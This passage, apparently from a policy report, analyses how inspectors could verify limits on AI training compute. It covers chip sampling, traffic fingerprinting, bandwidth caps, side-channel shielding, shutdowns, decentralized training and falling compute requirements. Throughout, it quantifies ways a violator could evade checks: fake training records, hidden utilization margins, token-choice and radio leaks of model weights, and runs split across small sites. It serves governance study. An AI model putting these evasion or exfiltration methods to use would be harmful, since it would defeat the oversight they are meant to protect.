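3. **Sample.** Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read its stored hashes. The developer has to match every hash to a declared run.
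4. **Re-run.** On a separate cluster that both sides trust, inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the declared training. Starting from one checkpoint, they should arrive very close to the next.
5. **Apply the rule.** The inspectors can now work out the size of the run from the transcript, which also lists the data.

The system relies on a set of weights being almost impossible to reach by accident. If a chip took part in a secret run, it holds a hash that matches none of the declared ones. The developer must then admit to the run or invent a false history for the weights.

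### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. Over the length of a run, the number they have to examine is:

chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of it:

q = (chips in the run ÷ all the developer's chips) × (1 − e^(−snapshots per day × days between inspections))

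Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses a few of them for a forbidden year-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Shavit cautiously assumes that chips work at their peak speed, so the run needs only 317 chips, or 0.317% of the developer's total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors come every 30 days, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from it. Multiplying the two percentages gives a q of about 0.3%.

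Inspectors would have to examine about 763 chips over the year, or 64 a month, for a 90% chance of catching the run, and twice as many for a 99% chance. At a more realistic utilization of 40%, the run would occupy more chips and be easier to find, so examining about 305 chips would give a 90% chance.

This is a modest burden, but it grows as the threshold falls. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the US–China coalition draft, the number of inspections rises from 763 to about 7,600. The guarantee also applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the threshold doesn't prove that the developer went past it. Inspectors can correct for this by setting their threshold at half the legal limit, which doubles the work.

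Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP across 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Under the same assumptions, the 20 million chips shipped by late 2025 would require about 460 inspectors, which would still be a small agency.

Speed is a bigger problem than staffing. A developer that used all 100,000 H100s at once could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A monthly inspection would almost certainly find the evidence, but too late to enforce a ban. To enforce one, inspectors would have to come every day or the chips would have to report their hashes automatically.

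The system also depends on inspectors being able to recognize a false transcript. Shavit left this as an open problem, and researchers have already fooled early versions of the re-run test. Requiring a developer to commit to its training data before the run begins would make a false transcript much harder to construct. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data as it trains, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance. This makes reinforcement learning the hardest kind of training to audit, and it is also the hardest to recognize from its power use.

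There are also practical difficulties. Repeating a stretch of training never gives exactly the same result, because of tiny variations in the hardware, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept. Many older chips lack the security features the logging needs. Developers would have to pause chips for snapshots, store checkpoints that can take up terabytes each and pay for the re-runs. Shavit doesn't estimate the total cost but says developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

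### Making the totals add up

A developer might declare one run honestly and conduct another in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks that would each make this difficult: security features inside the chips, devices that copy network traffic, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

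The sensors would support compute accounting, in which inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active and compare that with a calculation of how many hours the declared work should have taken. A large gap suggests undeclared work. Auditing how a company divides its computing between research and other uses would require the same accounting.

The difficulty is utilization, the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Suppose inspectors assume that a developer's 100,000 H100s run at 40% of peak speed, but its engineers secretly achieve 50%. The developer can then finish its declared work in 80% of the time. Over 90 days, the remaining time is enough for a hidden run of almost 8×10²⁵ FLOP, almost eight times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If the inspectors assume 50% instead, an honest developer that achieves only 40% will appear to be hiding a fifth of its work.

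Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such margins of error may be significant and suggest narrowing them by comparing the chips' power use with the pattern expected from the declared work. Even so, the method seems suited to limits around 10²⁷ FLOP, where a hidden run would take up a large part of the data center, but not to limits a hundred times lower.

Security features inside the chips would show inspectors most clearly what a data center had computed, since the chips could certify exactly what they had run. But Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable security technology from Intel and AMD in 2024. Hardware faults usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so fixing them could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

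Copying the traffic between servers avoids this problem, but a single connection can carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The devices would therefore have to record random samples, and nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

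### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A secret model is much less useful if it can never leave the data center. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore propose monitoring only the data center's connections to the outside world, which carry far less data than those inside it.

Their device calculates a hash of all the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the original data. The developer supplies it to a secure facility, which repeats the computation to confirm that the declared model produced those answers. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one:

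1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because passive glass splitters in the optical cables give both sides a copy of the light signal. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes are genuine. The device also rewrites unused parts of each data packet and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, since an operator could otherwise hide messages in the unused parts or in the timing.

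Some hidden messages would still get through. A language model normally chooses between several plausible next words, and an operator could encode messages in these choices. Repeating the computation limits this to about 0.1 bits per token. But a data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could still leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Developers could prevent most of this leakage by making their models' answers exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work by the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that this is possible without much loss of speed.

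They expect a small demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. They have simulated parts of the design in software but have not built the hardware.

### Limiting network bandwidth

Lucid Computing's design would make large training runs impractical without examining the data. It divides a data center into pods of 72 chips and limits each pod's outside connection to one gigabit a second, at least twice what the company thinks a pod needs to serve customers at full speed. A router sends each request to a random pod so that pods cannot easily pass work to one another.

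This hinders training because an ordinary training run exchanges changes to the model's weights about once a second. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of changes, at 8 bits per weight, is 8×10¹² bits, which would take more than two hours to send through a pod's connection. Some training methods exchange data much less often, and Lucid Computing tried to account for them.

It estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's biggest would take at least 350 times as long as usual. A run that 32,000 chips could otherwise finish in three months would take them more than 87 years. However, the company generated the analysis behind this figure with an AI model, and nobody has tested the design. The slowdown also depends on the connection speed limit. If the limit were ten times higher, training would take only 35 times as long as usual.

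The design does much less to limit the training of smaller models, because a single pod can train one without using its outside connection. By the earlier arithmetic, 72 Nvidia B200 chips using 8-bit numbers could complete about 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That reaches the coalition draft's limit for a whole run and far exceeds its limit for post-training, so bandwidth limits alone could not enforce either.

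Developers would also have to change how they work, because the pods could only run inference. A model that searched the web or ran code would have to send its instructions to computers outside the pods. Fine-tuning, debugging and most experiments would have to move to other clusters, which inspectors would need to monitor in some other way.

### Blocking hidden channels

Traffic recording and bandwidth limits fail if data can bypass the official cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the ways this could happen. Researchers have used ordinary memory chips as radio transmitters, sending 100,000 bits a second through a concrete wall. Others have used sound to send 17 million bits a second through steel. An operator could also send signals along power cables or through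 cooling water.

The study argues that inspectors don't have to stop every leak, because a model is very large. Suppose an operator can smuggle out 5 kilobits a second and wants to remove a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each:

70 billion × 8 bits = 5.6×10¹¹ bits

5.6×10¹¹ bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 1.12×10⁸ seconds, or about 3.5 years

Through the 40-megabit leak in the previous design, the same model would be out in under four hours.

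A basic law of communication, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, shows how to keep a leak small:

capacity = frequency bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Inspectors can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and increase the noise with jammers. To restrict a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit a second, they must make the signal less than a millionth as strong as the noise. Sensors and surprise inspections would discourage the operator from using a more powerful transmitter. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster, or up to $91 million for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Guards and inspectors would cost extra.

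The physics is sound, but the conclusion about cost rests on three weeks of reading by one researcher, and nobody has tried the defenses against a skilled opponent. A slow leak can also carry valuable data smaller than a whole model. At 5 kilobits a second, a LoRA add-on with 100 million parameters would take less than two days to leak. The same channel could carry 54 megabytes of text a day, more than enough to send out a secret model's research findings. Cankaya and colleagues recognize this risk and say inspectors would also have to check for unexplained computing inside the building.

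### Protecting trade secrets

Developers will resist any inspection that might expose their models to competitors, so most of these designs try to confine sensitive data to a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply and guard the machines, so they can believe the results. The developer controls what leaves the cluster and releases little more than whether each check passed or failed.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Tests so far |
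|---|---|---|
| Chips' own readings | Power, temperature and memory use | Nine chip types, up to eight chips together |
| Sensor on each chip | Detailed pattern of electric current | One chip |
| Meter for the building | Total power use | Simulation |
| Checking declared runs | Hashes and the results of checks | Small experiments with re-running |
| Recording outside traffic | Hashes and the results of checks | Software simulation of some parts |
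| Bandwidth limits | Amount of traffic | None |
| Blocking hidden channels | Layout and contents of the servers | None as a complete system |

The sensors could also expose a developer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered a neural network's design, and even its weights, from the physical signals a chip gives off. A fast sensor on every chip is better at recognizing disguised training, but it puts more of those secrets at risk. A slow meter for the whole building reveals much less. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public design for any sensor, and that inspectors read its records on site with the owner present, as they do at nuclear facilities.

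Inspection also puts customers' privacy at risk. Inspectors need the original questions to reproduce a model's answers, so the developer would have to store people's conversations for as long as the agreement required. Encryption and trusted clusters reduce the risk, but the archive would still be an attractive target for thieves.

### Switching the chips off

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a much simpler last resort for two rival states that can't agree on a monitoring method they both trust. Each state powers off or disconnects its AI chips and lets the other's inspectors confirm it. Inspectors can check this with existing equipment and without learning anything about anyone's models. They also don't need to distinguish training from inference, because neither is happening.

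Idling the chips would stop every service they were providing. Barnett doesn't estimate the cost, but the equipment alone gives some idea. Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026. Spread evenly over five years, that is nearly $20 million a day for idle chips, not counting losses to the companies and customers that depend on them.

A temporary or partial shutdown would cost less than a full, permanent one. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something suspicious should first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only then demand that the developer pause the cluster. The threat of a pause would also give developers a reason to accept monitoring, since a company that could prove what its chips were doing could keep them running.

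A large site could complete a forbidden run within hours of restarting, so after confirming a shutdown, inspectors would have to stay, leave meters and cameras that send an immediate alarm, or remove enough cables to make restarting slow. Chips that need regular licenses to run would provide another safeguard.

A shutdown also has to come before the dangerous model exists. Barnett points out that a model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that a state may have no way to prove it has deleted every copy. Once training is over, switching off a large data center does little to stop someone from running the model in a small one.

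## Could a large run be divided among many small sites?

Low-communication training could in principle let developers divide a large run among many small sites, which would make those sites a much harder problem for an enforcer. These methods let distant groups of chips work on one model while exchanging little data. Nobody has publicly used them for anything close to a frontier model. They are a minor worry for a limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, but they seriously weaken any attempt to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP by looking for suspicious buildings.

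### Why the chips normally sit together

The chips in an ordinary run have to combine their changes to the model's weights after every step, which can be several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Data centers carry this traffic on links of 400 gigabits a second or more, thousands of times faster than home broadband.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. For each update, a site would have to send and receive a 32-bit number for every parameter. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second:

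671 billion × 32 bits × 2 ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would have lasted more than 5,000 years.

### A few giant campuses

A company that lays its own cables can avoid this problem. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

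Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a much larger case, a 10 GW run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber. The sites would take about 5 seconds to process each batch and less than a quarter of a second to exchange the results. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. In 100 days, the sites could complete a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP.

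Splitting a run this way helps a company find enough electricity but does little to hide the run. The smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 MW, about 30 times the level at which satellites can usually identify a data center. Splitting also creates a loophole in any rule that caps the computing speed of a single site. The rule would have to count linked sites as one to close it, as the American rule on renting chips already does.

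### Training with occasional updates

For sites connected only by the internet, the main technique is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy independently for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and sends only that difference to the others.
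4. The sites average the differences, apply the result to the shared model and begin the next round.

In symbols, where α controls how far the shared model moves:

new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. In the DeepSeek example, that would reduce the time spent on exchanges from more than 5,000 years to about 11.

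Developers can also shrink the updates by using fewer bits for each number or by sending only the largest changes. The most aggressive compression in a large published run was 146-fold. Combined with 500 steps between exchanges, it would cut the 11 years to about four weeks. Epoch AI cautions that many of these methods are untested at scale or in combination, but expects enough of them to work that bandwidth won't limit such runs anytime soon.

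Dividing a run also makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Two copies may find different good solutions whose average is worse than either. In published experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single site to produce an equally good model.

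Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because a site can attempt tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only the results. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, used more than 800 nodes (separate groups of chips) this way for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The US–China coalition draft's 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training may therefore be even harder to enforce against developers who split up the work than its limit on whole runs.

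### The largest runs so far

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, was an early large example of training a model from scratch over the internet. It has 10 billion parameters and took 6×10²² FLOP on at most 112 H100s in 14 nodes. Nous Research followed with Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters and took about 3×10²³ FLOP by the standard formula.

In May 2026, the largest published run based on DiLoCo was Covenant-72B, at 72 billion parameters and 4.8×10²³ FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with suitable hardware could join, and that at least 70 participants did. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, using eight or more B200 chips apiece. They computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

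The 70-second figure seems inconsistent with the connection speeds in the same paper. A compressed update is about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at the stated 110 megabits a second, so some participants may have had faster connections. A slower exchange would have made the run longer but not impossible.

Covenant-72B performed about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way and released in 2023. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Covenant-72B scored 67% and Llama 2 scored 66%. But another distributed model in the same comparison, Consilience, scored 24%, no better than guessing.

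These runs are tiny by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized models had used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4. The first cluster at Colossus 2 could do all the arithmetic for Covenant-72B in a little over an hour. Covenant-72B is no longer especially large even among open projects. The Marin project began a conventional run in August 2026 that should take about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula, five times as much as Covenant-72B (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Prime Intellect itself used a central cluster for its next model, INTELLECT-3.

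Covenant-72B is also weak evidence about whether a large run could be hidden. Seventeen participants with eight B200s each have the computing power of about 300 H100s, which would draw well under 1 MW. Satellites would probably have missed the hardware even if it had all been in one building. The project publicly split the work to pool chips from many owners.

### How far it could grow

The size of decentralized training runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. But the largest decentralized run grew only about eightfold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year. At that pace decentralized training would never catch up, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

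The main obstacle is gathering enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the most encouraging precedent. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts its peak at 280,000 graphics chips. At its peak speed, the project could have completed about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run. The Bitcoin network, a more commercial comparison, uses about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same amount of money would pay for an AI data center capable of 3×10²⁷ FLOP.

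Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralized networks could eventually run training 50 to 5,000 times larger than they had managed so far, but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. This seems reasonable for volunteers and small companies, but a government or rich company that wanted to evade a ban could buy the chips itself instead of recruiting participants.

### What a determined violator could do

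Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models this case. A developer splits its chips into groups no faster than 16 H100s, the level at which the US–China coalition draft would start monitoring, and links them by ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. It is willing to train for about two years. The longest worthwhile run follows from a formula:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

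Training runs have a maximum useful length, because a run that goes on too long would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods and more money. At recent rates of progress, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed progress sharply, it would be about two years, so a successful treaty would also give cheaters more time to finish a run.

| Useful compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-site run of equal quality |
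|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP |

The first column already allows for the losses from splitting, and the last column also allows for a shortage of memory. A small site can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. In the bottom row, the run would need more than 200 trillion tokens, about 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Rahman concedes that it is generous to assume the violator would have that much good data.

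A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP therefore looks very easy to break with two small clusters, and a medium-sized company could break one at 10²⁵. A ban at 10²⁶ would be absurdly expensive to break, since the developer would spend $3.8 billion on about 75,000 chips to get a model of roughly GPT-4's scale. Finishing in six months instead of two years would take at least four times as many chips, which would raise the cost at every level.

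The estimates at the top of the range are uncertain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B supports Rahman's model at 72 billion parameters, but with only about 17 contributors. The conclusion about 10²⁴ needs almost no extrapolation because it involves only two sites.

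### Why a monitoring limit might be 16 chips

The coalition draft sets its monitoring limit at 16 H100s to make splitting a run difficult, although 16 alone are far too few to break its ban in a reasonable time. If clusters of up to 1,000 chips were exempt, the 3,200 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would fit in four unmonitored sites. With an exemption for only 16, a developer would need 200 sites, even before allowing for the losses.

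A low limit makes the losses from splitting a run much larger. In Rahman's model, splitting a run of 10²⁵ operations roughly triples its cost. At 10²⁶ operations, a split run costs nearly 40 times as much as doing the same useful work in one building. Fewer than 2,000 H100s could finish the single-building run in two years for about $100 million, using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization.

A building with 2,000 H100s would already be hard to pick out from above, so dividing the chips among smaller sites would do little more to hide them. The benefit to the developer is mostly legal. An unregistered cluster of 2,000 chips would itself violate the agreement, but a cluster of 16 would not, so an inspector who found one would still have to prove that it was part of a forbidden run.

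Rahman would tighten the rule by counting memory as well as speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster can stay under the speed limit and still hold a large model. Requiring registration of clusters with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ run by about 50% and force the developer to use about five times as many sites to reach the same quality. Ordinary eight-chip servers would remain exempt.

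### The signals that remain

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that low-communication training defeats enforcement methods that look for concentrated computing. This is right about methods that look for cooling towers, substations or unusual electricity bills. The 4,706 sites in the largest case would draw about 120 MW in total, but each would use 26 kW, less than many shops.

Monitoring or slowing internet traffic is not a promising substitute. Most traffic is encrypted, and a small site might send no more data than a household. Cutting connections from 100 to 10 megabits a second would raise the estimated cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But American download speeds already average 310 megabits a second, so a government would have to slow everyone's internet drastically.

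The chips themselves are harder to hide, because splitting a run increases the number a developer must buy. Rahman considers a registry with location checks the best countermeasure. The authority would notice if thousands of chips stopped responding at once, though many existing chips can't perform location checks. Koopmanschap and Barten add that low-bandwidth training could make consumer graphics cards more useful to a violator, which would widen that gap in a registry.

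Reports from insiders are the other strong signal. Hundreds of sites need far more buyers, installers and technicians than one, and any of them could report the run. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill to create similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests also offering rewards for reporting forbidden training runs.

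| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Slowing connections | High | Low | Extreme |

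These ratings are Rahman's judgments rather than test results, but the weaker ratings against states are plausible because a government can refuse to let inspectors in and threaten workers who talk.

Barnett would go further and restrict research that advances distributed training. This restriction would be hard to justify to the companies doing the research, because the same methods help them reuse old chips and keep a run going when hardware fails. It would also come too late for DiLoCo, which is already published.

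## Does the size of a training run still show how capable a model is?

A small hidden run matters only if a run of that size can produce a dangerous model. Among models built at about the same time by similar methods, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. Compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less of it. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, including some that had advanced the frontier. A compute threshold can still identify companies that deserve a closer look, but it won't limit what AI can do for long unless someone keeps lowering it.

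### The case for compute

Researchers judge a language model's early training by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, provided the developer increases the model's size and its data in the right proportion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, uses these laws to justify regulating by compute, on the grounds that more compute means lower loss and lower loss generally means a more capable model.

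Compute also has practical advantages. A developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before the run begins, so it can calculate the total compute in advance, while testing has to wait until there is a model to test. Large runs are also expensive, which keeps the number of regulated companies small. The hardware and buildings for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost $1.8 billion, more than universities and most businesses can afford.

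Training compute predicts loss better than it predicts any particular skill. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, but performance jumped once training compute reached about 2×10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Even if they are right, this offers regulators little reassurance, because many harmful tasks also succeed or fail as a whole.

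*Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) offers some recent support for using training compute as a proxy for capability. It estimates the best score that models with a given amount of pre-training compute can reach after post-training. That score stayed fairly stable over time on four of six kinds of task, but kept rising in mathematics. The estimates had a calibration error of 2.2% on unfamiliar data, compared with 3.6% for a method that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped somewhat.

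The law journal article proposes using compute only as a filter that shows a regulator where to look more closely, and that the regulator updates as technology changes. The treaty proposals rely on compute much more heavily, because a ban may fail completely if it misses one capable model, while a reporting law can still work if it misses a few.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with considerably less, according to a company statement that co-founder Sam McCandlish published on December 4, 2026. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, McCandlish expects that progress could speed up even if training runs do not grow much. The Chinese technology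 site IT之家 describes the statement in detail in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

McCandlish gave no total for any individual model, so "most" could exclude the very strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a reply on backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, and guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable used more than 10²⁶. According to backslashN in the same discussion, McCandlish clarified that the figures include post-training, so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by leaving out reinforcement learning.

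The statement is still surprising given the general trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Grok-3 had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, so on that trend the largest models of early 2026 would have used more than 5×10²⁶ FLOP. At least one leading company was apparently competing with far less compute.

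Outside estimates of a model's training compute now look less reliable. Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, but now thinks several of them were probably below 10²⁶. A regulator checking a developer's figure against independent estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which is enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

The consequences are worse for detecting hidden runs. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, needs about 290 days for 10²⁶ FLOP. If a frontier model needs a third of that compute, 3,300 H100s could train it in the same time, in a building that is hard to tell from its neighbors. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A, for example, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that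 every cluster big enough to exploit them is being monitored.

Nesov is less alarmed, because the threat depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and the strongest models may still need more than 10²⁶. A secret project would also need Anthropic's methods, which the company does not publish. Training compute figures usually cover only the run that produced the final model, not the experiments that taught the developer how to train it. A newcomer without those lessons would probably need much more compute in total.

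### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress, in this context, means a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

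Here k shows how much a model gains from extra compute, and b shows the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the compute required is therefore:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold

The answer is very sensitive to k. The three families of Meta models that Ho and colleagues used gave central estimates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold improvement, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The researchers also had too little data to test whether progress is equally fast for large and small runs, which a regulator worried about small runs would want to know.

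Other methods give very different answers. An earlier paper, led by Anson Ho in 2024, found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pre-training fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a collection of published and informal estimates, finds that most measurements at a fixed performance lie between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold, but it holds model size and the amount of data constant, which leaves out gains from choosing them better.

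MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the other extreme. It tracks the least compute used to reach each level of ability among models from 2023 to 2025. That amount fell sixteenfold a year at the median level and sixtyfold a year by a weighted average. These figures include post-training. The essay forecasts a fall of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.

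A comment on the LessWrong version of that essay objects that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models then look very efficient by comparison. The commenter expects that leaving those two out would bring the estimate close to earlier ones. This seems a good reason not to treat sixtyfold as the speed at which algorithms improve. The objection matters less to an enforcer, who has to worry about later models that match the original with much less compute, even if the original was trained inefficiently.

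The table applies each rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. As before, the chip counts are based on H100s running at 40% utilization for 90 days.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Needed after two years | H100s | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP | 12,600 | 4.9 years |
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3-fold | 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.8×10²⁴ FLOP | 890 | 15 months |
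| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3.9×10²³ FLOP | 130 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.8×10²² FLOP | 9 | 7 months |

In the threefold row, the developer needs a third of 10²⁶ FLOP after one year and a ninth, or about 10²⁵, after two. The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast, since it implies that nine chips could train a model as capable as a frontier model in three months.

Chips also improve. If the performance of each chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, that growth and the threefold rate together cut the number of new chips needed for a fixed ability by a factor of 4.8 each year. After two years, an ability that took 32,000 chips would take about 1,400 new ones. At the 1.9 kW that a GB200 draws, they would use less than 3 MW before cooling, well under the 10 MW at which satellites become useful.

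Barnett concludes from this kind of arithmetic that the authority has to keep lowering its threshold for watched data centers, or they will be allowed to train models that the rule was meant to prevent. It also has to find and watch ever smaller clusters, and if progress never stopped, a single consumer graphics card would eventually be enough to train such a model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a ban that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to 10²⁴ after a little over four years, and a 10²⁴ run needs so few chips that the building housing them would show no distinctive outward sign. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research too.

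These trends come from a period when developers could train ever larger models, and a ban might slow that progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. Both help large runs more than small ones. If that is typical, a violator restricted to small clusters would gain less from new algorithms than the averages imply, and some of the apparently steady progress results from growing compute.

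Progress also appears to have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had released for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. Since February 2026, the logarithm of perplexity, a common measure of loss, has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. The figures do not separate better algorithms from larger runs. Even so, a regulator would be taking a risk by assuming that the requirement will fall at its old rate.

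### Reinforcement learning, copying and longer answers

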